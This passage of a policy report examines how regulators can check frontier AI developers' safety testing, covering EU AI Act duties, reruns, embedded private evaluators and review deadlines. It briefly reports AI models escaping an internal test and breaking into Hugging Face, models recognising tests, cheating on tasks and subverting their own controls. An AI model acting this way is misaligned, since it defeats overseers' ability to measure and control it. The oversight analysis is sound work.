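Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of the intrusion from a company blog post. Euractiv, however, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notice followed the blog post, and the Code gives a signatory five days after it becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity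 breach to send its first report. The Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI for a late notice in July anyway, because its enforcement powers hadn't begun, although developers' duties had applied since August 2025.

It is harder to say whether the Act required OpenAI to report at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a company becomes a "provider" by placing a model on the market. The Huxiu writer concludes that a model still in testing may fall outside the duties to test, document and report, even if it is more dangerous than anything on sale. One of the two models was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to Stan. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the duties covered it, but it is less clear whether they covered the other model.

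The Commission can reply in part that once a company sells a model, its duties cover the earlier stages too, because the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run. It also learns from the notice under Article 52 that a large model exists or will soon exist. But companies report training compute in that notice, not test results, and the Model Report comes only with release. A company that keeps a powerful model for its own use might never have to write one. Huxiu's writer notes that American states have begun to bring the training stage into their laws. California counts the compute from further training towards its threshold, and Illinois names development as a trigger, though the main disclosure duties in both states still begin with deployment.

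### Making the evidence more reliable

The threat of a fine should deter a developer from lying to the Commission, but it does less to deter careless testing that is accurately reported. The Commission can fine negligence as well as intent, but Anthropic's miscounted survey answer shows how hard it would be to tell negligence from an ordinary mistake. A single missing response is a small error, and METR found it only because it could see the details. Heavy fines for incomplete answers might also lead companies to let their lawyers write everything. Anthropic volunteered embarrassing facts in its August report, and a regulator should want companies to keep doing so.

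Whistleblowers can reveal what no document contains, including a test that managers cancelled or never ordered. In November 2025 the Commission launched the AI Office's whistleblower tool, a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. One of OpenAI's testers could have used it in May to report the unusual communications. But many of the people who know about a test at OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States, where EU protection against retaliation would be hard to enforce. An anonymous tip also gives the Office only a reason to ask questions, and it needs staff to pursue them.

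Better reporting standards would cost less. A developer could tell the regulator in advance which tests it plans to run, then report every run, the exact version tested, the computing budget and any changes to the model since. The regulator could then see whether the developer had run a test five times and reported only the lowest score, or had tested an old checkpoint. Medical researchers similarly register clinical trials in advance so that they can't quietly drop the failures. For surveys, METR recommended larger samples, finer answer options and different framing. But a standard that specified which tests to run would soon be out of date, since models have already become too capable for some of the best ones.

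Rerunning a random sample of the developer's tests would make the fines more credible. Suppose a developer reports 40 results, of which 4 are seriously wrong. If the AI Office reruns 5 of them, it has a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. Rerunning 10 raises the chance to 70 per cent. UK AISI reported an average cost of about $10 a run for one set of hacking tests. At that rate, running each of the 10 tests 1,000 times would cost about $100,000. Staff time might cost more than that, but the total would be far less than the cost of repeating all 40 tests.

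The Office would have to choose which tests to rerun after the developer has submitted its results, and it would need the same model version and settings that the developer used. The AI Act may also restrict reruns, because the Office can test a model for compliance only after finding the developer's information insufficient. Routine reruns would probably have to rely on its separate power to investigate systemic risks. A rerun only shows whether a developer's test gives the reported result. If the test is too easy, or the model recognises that it is being tested, the rerun will produce the same misleading score.

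For the most serious risks, a government can write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers can't choose the questions or train on them. The United States has begun to do this for hacking. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, national security agencies are building a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, and developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the standard.

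## Can accredited private evaluators do the reviewing?

Private evaluators, like federally funded research centres, can provide outside expertise, and several already know the leading models better than most governments do. A regulator short of staff could hand much of its second-stage review to these evaluators. How much it could trust their results depends largely on whom they have to please.

Three arrangements are in use or proposed. The regulator can appoint and pay experts itself, as the European Commission may do under the AI Act. A law can require developers to hire an auditor from a list of licensed firms, as the draft Great American AI Act would. Or a developer can invite evaluators on negotiated terms, as Anthropic did in October 2026 and OpenAI did in November.

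| | Experts appointed by the Commission | Auditors under the draft US Act | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | The Commission | The developer, from a list CAISSI licenses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | The Commission | Presumably the developer | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing |
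| Access | What the Commission demands, up to employee level | "Sufficient" access to company materials | Employee-like | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks |
| Who sees the findings | The Commission | CAISSI, and state attorneys general who opt in | The public, minus redactions | The public, minus redactions and anything on internal-only models |
| Legal effect | Can support a formal request or a fine | Can lead to a referral for prosecution or fines | None | None |

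### Experts the Commission appoints

Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission can publish a call for experts and build a standing list, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through ordinary EU procurement. Once it has a list, it can pick from it without another selection procedure, which could save months.

Before appointing anyone, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also check for contracts from at least the previous 12 months with the developer under review "or any other provider". The expert signs a declaration of interests, and the developer may object. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify.

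The difficulty is that almost everyone who can test a frontier model has signed a contract with a developer in the past year. METR, for example, has worked with five developers and assists the AI Office. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but it tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, which is a contract. Read literally, the look-back covers an unpaid tester with a non-disclosure agreement as well as a consultancy that earns millions from the same developer.

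The regulation only requires the Commission to take such contracts into account, so it could still appoint METR. A developer facing a fine would certainly raise the point, though, and the Commission would need to be ready to justify its choice. The sensible distinction seems to be between accepting a developer's money and accepting access. Access also gives a developer some leverage, since it can refuse next time, and METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies shaped the process behind its Frontier Risk Report. But an evaluator that can survive without a developer's money is in a better position to report bad news.

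The look-back also has no counterpart after the job ends. Experts must stay independent while they serve, but the regulation's article on experts doesn't stop them from joining the developer a month later. The same regulation is stricter with the outside lawyers and technical experts a developer hires to read the Commission's confidential file. They must tell the Commission if they go to work for the developer, or another company in the same markets, within three years of the investigation's end. Oddly, the experts who evaluated the model have no similar duty.

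An appointed expert cannot make decisions, and has no right to publish the findings because EU rules on professional secrecy apply. The findings matter when the Commission acts on them, for example by asking the developer for stronger safeguards.

### Auditors from a licensed list

Obernolte and Trahan released their draft on 4 June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that CAISSI would license "independent verification organisations", and that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. CAISSI could revoke a licence if an organisation materially failed to stay independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the audits would take place twice a year. IAPP calls the organisations "state-licensed", but the sponsors' summary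 says CAISSI would license them.

The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This is an audit of the company rather than a second-stage review of each flagged model, so a model released just after one audit might go almost six months before an outsider looked at how the company had handled it. The auditor couldn't hold up a release, but it would report to CAISSI and could refer violations to the attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

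The draft would also make auditors immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. This is reasonable in one respect, since few firms would enter a market in which one missed flaw could bankrupt them. But immunity removes one of the main penalties for careless work, and the draft's other safeguard, the licence, depends on CAISSI's willingness to revoke it.

In a question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's sponsors argue that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". That may be right about recruiting staff, but it doesn't follow that a private auditor will be quick to find fault with the client that hired it.

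None of this is law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported a day after the draft's release that nobody had formally introduced it in Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a three-year override of state rules. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called the override a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors have since turned to passing parts of the draft separately.

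The idea has also reached the states. An op-ed from Fathom, which developed the idea, lists bills, study measures and pilots "from California to Connecticut" (Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*). Study measures and pilots fall well short of a requirement to hire an auditor. California's SB 813 of 2025, an early version of the idea, would have had the state approve private certifiers and given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits. It stalled in a Senate committee that year.

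### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff had company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic by 15 October. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

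Those terms had their first big test in November, when METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR had negotiated the right to disclose Anthropic's heavy redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what was left out.

Outsiders still can't check the work, and neither could the House of Commons business committee. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee had only the public version, but the AI Office could probably demand the unredacted one if it needed it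 to assess compliance with the AI Act.

Anthropic pays some of its outside evaluators but not others. METR takes no payment, but Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models and safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times what Congress appropriated for CAISI in 2026. Under the criteria Anthropic published a month later, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but Faculty might. Anthropic has itself said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

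OpenAI's scheme is narrower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

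The other three assessors have different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own controls. METR will start with misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward). Goodfire studies models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is some evidence of independence.

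Apollo's publication terms with OpenAI show how much the details can affect what an evaluator may report. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance.

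Von Arx's complaint is fair as a reading of Altman's promise, though the terms are still better than they were in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication. The more worrying restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, which the AI Act may not cover at all. Transluce will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its published terms don't provide for sharing them with any government body.

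An invited evaluator has no power to delay a release or demand a change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

### The case for using them anyway

The clearest advantage of private evaluators is speed. Anthropic had six outsiders at work little more than a month after promising to bring them in, far faster than the Commission hires. Private evaluators also aren't bound by the Commission's pay scales or citizenship rule.

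Private evaluators can also spread rare skills further than any one agency can. If regulators in Brussels, London and Washington each need biologists who understand both dangerous pathogens and language models, one private team could serve all three. An evaluator that works with several developers can also compare them, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report.

It is less certain whether anyone can accredit such bodies yet, because accreditation works best where there is an agreed way to do the job. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Her objection is strongest for loss of control. Tests for hacking are more mature, so a regulator could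 reasonably license evaluators for those first. A licence for loss-of-control evaluators could currently certify their staff, security and finances, but hardly their methods.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The regulator accredited the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

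Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, auditors no longer competed for clients. The researchers assigned them to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A separate team back-checked a random fifth of the readings by repeating them. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

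Audits under the old system were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

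All of the auditors were accredited, so accreditation alone wasn't enough. But the trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or the back-checks.

It also carries over to AI imperfectly. A smokestack has a true particulate reading that a second team can measure, but METR's time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Two honest evaluators could count it differently, so an agency that punished every mismatch would punish honest people. Random assignment is also somewhat less effective when there are few evaluators and developers. With three licensed evaluators and a handful of developers, an evaluator has a one-in-three chance of being assigned the same developer again, and so has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

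Paying evaluators centrally avoids both problems. The regulator would collect a levy from developers and pass it on to evaluators, which would cost the industry the same as hiring them directly. The draft Great American AI Act would let CAISSI charge fees to large developers, so such a levy is plausible.

### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further than Gujarat and let the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. It has long relied on designated people in industry, and from 2009 Boeing ran its own unit that could approve work on the agency's behalf. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the unit, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

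The MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Key FAA engineers didn't know how far the design had changed. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

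An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA had perceived potential undue pressure.

Delegation can work. The FAA delegated heavily through a long period in which fatal accidents on US airlines were extremely rare, and it couldn't have certified modern aircraft with its own staff. MCAS went wrong because the agency decided how closely to look based on an early description, and nobody made it look again when the design changed. AI models change more often than aircraft do, so a regulator that outsources reviews needs to hear about each change directly from the developer. Congress responded to the crashes in December 2020 by requiring the FAA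 to approve the individual company employees who act for it, among other reforms.

### Europe's medical-device queue

Licensed auditors for AI would most resemble the EU's "notified bodies", private organisations that certify medical devices before sale. National authorities designate them, and manufacturers choose and pay them. The system lost much of its credibility after 2010, when French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had certified PIP's quality controls for years. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. The immunity in the American draft might well block that kind of claim.

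The EU tightened its medical device rules in 2017. Every notified body had to qualify again under stricter standards, and national authorities and the European Commission assessed each one jointly. Manufacturers also needed new certificates for devices already on sale, so demand for reviews rose while the few notified bodies were being assessed.

By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were valid at the start of 2022, and most were due to expire by May 2024. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then. The EU extended the deadlines to 2027 for higher-risk devices and 2028 for the others.

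The 2017 rules were made for good reasons, and manufacturers contributed to the delay by applying late or with incomplete files. But using private reviewers only moved the bottleneck from the reviews to the supply of approved reviewers, and partly to the officials who had to approve them. AI would start with a much smaller pool of reviewers. If a law required every large developer to hire a licensed evaluator from a fixed date, CAISI's small staff would have to license enough evaluators before then.

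### The work that stays with the agency

Outsourcing therefore shrinks an agency's workload by less than it first appears. Take the agency in the earlier worked example, which has 1,056 person-weeks a year and 60 flagged models that need 24 person-weeks each. Suppose private evaluators do every first review. The agency still has to:

- read and question each report, at 4 person-weeks a model (240);
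- redo one review in five from scratch, the Gujarat rate (288);
- vet and supervise ten accredited evaluators, at 12 person-weeks each (120).

That makes 648 person-weeks, against 1,440 if the agency did all the reviews itself. These numbers are illustrative, but the saving is real, and the agency could finish its work with time to spare if it kept its staff. If 16 of its 40 technical people left for better-paid jobs at the new evaluators, it would have about 634 person-weeks, too few to supervise the evaluators properly.

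Accreditation could include a practical exam modelled on the concealed-objective experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. An agency could give applicants a model with a planted flaw, using a new flaw each time. This would reveal more about an applicant's skill than a list of qualifications, although finding a planted flaw may be easier than finding one that nobody intended.

Rechecking evaluators' work only deters soft reviews if a bad result has consequences. Suppose an evaluator could earn $1 million in repeat business by going easy on a developer. If the agency redoes one review in five and always spots a soft report, the penalty has to exceed $5 million to outweigh that gain. If the agency spots only half of the soft reports it rechecks, the penalty has to exceed $10 million. When evaluators are immune from lawsuits, nearly all of that penalty has to come from losing the licence,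 and an agency that needs all three of its licensed evaluators will hesitate to remove one. Central payment reduces the problem because it leaves the developer with less repeat business to offer.

An agency can't delegate the final decision to a private evaluator, partly for legal reasons. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions can hand broad discretion to outside bodies. American courts also allow agencies to use private organisations if the agency keeps control, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. An evaluator can report, for example, that a model guided amateurs through 6 of the 20 steps in a dangerous procedure, but a public official has to decide whether 6 is too many and defend that decision in court.

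## What should happen when a review is not finished on time?

A developer may be ready to release a flagged model before a public official has made the final decision about it. A law can set a default outcome that applies if the official hasn't decided by the deadline. An agency with plenty of staff would seldom need it. The agency in the worked example receives 60 flagged models a year but can finish only 44 reviews, so the default outcome would apply to more than a quarter of the models.

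### Who bears the cost of delay

When the review deadline passes, a law can let the developer release the model, forbid release until the agency decides, or permit release on conditions, such as limiting it to selected customers. It can also give the agency more time, though that only postpones the choice.

| When the deadline passes | Who bears the cost of delay | What this encourages the agency to do | What this encourages the developer to do |
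|---|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | The public, which may get a dangerous model | Hurry, or let hard cases through | Answer questions slowly |
| Release barred | The developer and its would-be customers | Take its time, since people blame it for accidents more than for delays | Send a complete file early, then press for a decision |
| Release on conditions | Both, in part | Choose conditions it can check cheaply | Accept limits in order to start selling |
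| Clock extended | Depends on whether the model is on sale meanwhile | Extend again | Plan for a later release, or stop cooperating if the law lets it |

Whether a late review should block a model's release or allow it depends partly on how much harm the unreviewed model could do. Suppose a 90-day delay costs $90 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. If a possible accident would cost $1 billion, blocking release is worthwhile only if the review would cut the chance of that accident by at least 9 percentage points. If the accident would cost $100 billion, a cut of 0.09 points is enough. These figures are invented, but they suggest that one default won't suit every flagged model. The choice also depends on whether the developer can undo a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

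Developers sometimes extend the time themselves. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the model to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might delay the model again if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Six weeks is longer than the US government's voluntary testing window, but nothing obliges Anthropic's competitors to wait.

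### How a queue forms

The agency in the worked example falls 16 reviews behind every year. After about eight months, 11 models are waiting, and the next one to arrive faces this wait before anyone starts on it:

11 models ÷ 44 reviews a year = 0.25 years, or about 91 days

The review itself takes another four weeks, so if the law gave the agency 90 days to finish, it would start missing the deadline sooner, between the fifth and sixth months, when seven or eight models were waiting. With a 30-day deadline, a four-week review leaves two days to spare, so the agency would be late almost from the start.

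The effect of a missed deadline depends on whether the law then bars or allows release. If it bars release until the review is finished, the agency eventually reviews every model, but the wait grows by more than four months each year and exceeds a year before the end of the third year. If the law allows release after 90 days and the agency drops expired cases, the queue stops growing, but 16 models a year are released without review. The agency can at least choose which 16 by reviewing the riskiest models first instead of working in order of arrival. Extending the deadline by 30 days makes room for three or four more models in the queue, but that room fills in less than three months.

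The example assumes that models arrive evenly, but real releases bunch together. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) note that developers recently released six models in three months, and wonder whether the American testing centre, then called CAISI, could review all the queued models within 90 days. According to Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, a think tank put the centre's staff at about 30 that spring. At the worked example's rates, 30 technical staff could finish about eight reviews in three months, so the centre could review six models only if at least 22 of its staff were technical reviewers.

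### Thirty days in Washington

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains no rule for tests that are still unfinished when the government's 30 days of access to a model end. The order applies to models that cross a classified threshold for hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. In May 2026, a month before President Trump signed it, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, had said that companies should release risky AI models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug".

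The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who may get a model well before the public does. Testers could therefore have more than 30 days before a general release if the developer lets them keep their access. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer can offer less.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump dropped that draft because he worried that it would stifle innovation. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a commentary on the order from the think tank CNAS, adds that some industry officials thought 90 days too onerous for their release schedules. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing in the same words as the final order. Cutting the window therefore gave testers less time but did not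 change the scheme's voluntary status.

The industry did have a reasonable argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a company taking part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that doesn't. A voluntary deadline therefore delays the companies that cooperate, and a longer window gives them more reason to stay out. Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the delay was worth accepting, given the threat from models that are good at hacking.

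The Brennan Center calls it "anybody's guess" what would happen if the 30 days ran out before the government finished its review. It reads the order as letting the developer go ahead, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes possible gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the window is too short to find the risks. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors, but acknowledges that they would require more time and resources in a process already short of both.

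The window also covers only release outside the company. While a developer waits for the government, it can use the model for its own research, which makes the wait less of a burden. James Sanders, a commentator at CNAS, warned that this could push companies to keep more of their models for internal use. That would shift the risk to internal use, which the order doesn't cover. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test.

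In practice, developers did wait for the government. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and before anyone had set up its testing process, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that this removed the models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which it said was at the government's request. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials would approve access customer by customer. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had agreed to a broad launch.

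The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, so its phrase "de facto licensing" needs some caution. But OpenAI's own announcement confirms the request, and OpenAI had good reason to comply because it had just seen Anthropic lose its customers. GPT-5.6 was therefore released under conditions that lasted 12 days, although no published rule provided for the conditions or their length.

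The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The framework may contain a rule for reviews that reach day 31, but companies that haven't seen it can't plan around it, and the public can't tell whether officials follow it.

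### Clocks in two American bills

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced that December, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The under secretary heading the office could then have opened a review, with 90 days to complete it.

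The under secretary could prohibit release if the review found that the developer hadn't sufficiently reduced chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could request another review, also limited to 90 days, and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days as well. With five days for each notice of results, a developer that lost twice and then won on appeal could wait 280 days, plus the time it took to prepare its requests.

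Section 5 of the bill, which sets this timetable, doesn't specify what happens if a review takes longer than 90 days. Any default outcome would have to come from the separate section on developers' duties before release. But the power to prohibit a model depends on a determination made in a review, so an under secretary who hadn't finished would have had no basis for a ban. The 90 days also start only when the office accepts the developer's notice, so a busy office could easily have gained time by delaying acceptance. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

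The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, puts a time limit on restrictions instead of reviews. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. Without such an order, developers could release models without permission if they published a report on each model's capabilities and risks.

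Under this design, the public bears the risk if the agency is slow, because a restriction ends unless officials act in time. The agency also has more work. If each fresh finding took a full four-week review, keeping one model off the market for a year would take about four reviews, or 96 person-weeks, which is 9 per cent of the worked example's annual capacity. The EU's new regulation has the opposite weakness, since it sets no limit on how long an interim measure can keep a model off the market. A 45-day limit protects developers better, but it suits disputes over evidence that officials already hold. An agency that has to build a new test for an unfamiliar risk might not finish in time.

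The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also accounts for possible delay by the agency in writing its own rules. It gives the under secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Even if the agency misses that deadline, large developers must publish a framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later.

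### Two defaults in Brussels

The AI Act has no approval stage, so a developer can release a model in the EU before the AI Office has reviewed it. The developer must meet its duties under the Act and, if it signed the code of practice, send the AI Office a Model Report, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can still demand changes or a recall after release.

The Act has a different default for a developer that disputes its place in the systemic-risk class. Neither Article 52 nor the Commission's guidelines set a deadline for the Commission to answer, and the extra duties apply while the developer waits. A delay therefore means some compliance work for the developer, but it can keep selling, and the extra duties still protect the public.

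That seems a sensible default, but it gives the Commission little reason to hurry. A company with a harmless model just above the threshold might do months of unnecessary work. Its legal remedy is also slow, because under the EU treaties it can sue only if it has formally called on the Commission to act and the Commission has taken no position within two months.

The Commission is used to much stricter deadlines when it reviews company mergers. It has 25 working days for a first look at a deal and 90 more for an in-depth investigation, which extensions can lengthen to 125. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the merger as approved, so the Commission can't keep putting off a difficult case. The companies also want a quick answer, because they can't complete the deal until it is approved.

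The Commission deals with several hundred mergers a year and hardly ever lets one through by failing to decide in time, partly because most are simple and go through a shortened procedure. It also has ways to avoid missing the deadline. The 25 days begin only when the notification is complete, and in difficult cases the companies may spend months discussing a draft with officials beforehand. The Commission can also suspend the deadline if the companies don't supply information it has demanded. As a result, the whole process often takes much longer than the legal review period.

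AI developers would find it harder to spend months discussing a draft with the agency, because they often keep training a model until shortly before release. If a law let them release a model when the agency had not decided by the deadline, the agency would need other ways to gain time, such as pausing the deadline when the developer changes the model or holds back test results. It should also publish how long each review took from first contact, so that others can tell whether the official deadline actually limits the length of reviews.

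Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger normally have to notify the authorities and wait 30 days. If the authorities haven't asked for anything more by then, the companies may complete the deal, but the government can still sue to undo it later. An AI law could likewise let a model go on sale at the review deadline without treating the model as safe.

### What happened when silence stopped meaning yes

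The United States has tried both letting companies proceed and making them wait when the review of a new chemical is late. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before it began making a new chemical. The agency could extend the review period to 180 days. If it did not act in that time, the company could start production.

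The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that companies had submitted about 32,000 new chemicals and that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500. Many of the others were presumably harmless. But only about 15 per cent of the notices included any health or safety test data, so the EPA often had to estimate the risk from similar chemicals. The default gave companies little reason to produce more data, since missing tests made it harder for the agency to object in time.

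Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA now has to make a finding on every new chemical before the company can begin production. The 90-day deadline remains, but if the EPA misses it, the company still has to wait for a decision, and the EPA has to refund its fee.

By early 2017, about 600 chemicals were awaiting a decision, roughly twice the usual number. The EPA cleared that backlog within months, but it typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of new-chemical reviews on time from 2017 to 2022, according to the GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023). The GAO partly blamed gaps in workforce planning. Refunding fees for late reviews did little to speed them up, perhaps because the fee for most companies was only $16,000 for much of that period.

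Congress thus shifted the burden of delay from the public to the companies without ensuring that the agency had enough staff for the new work. An AI law that barred release until the regulator made a positive finding could easily repeat the mistake. The safety gain from the reversal is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many more chemicals EPA would have restricted before 2016 under the new rules.

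### Drug approvals and target dates

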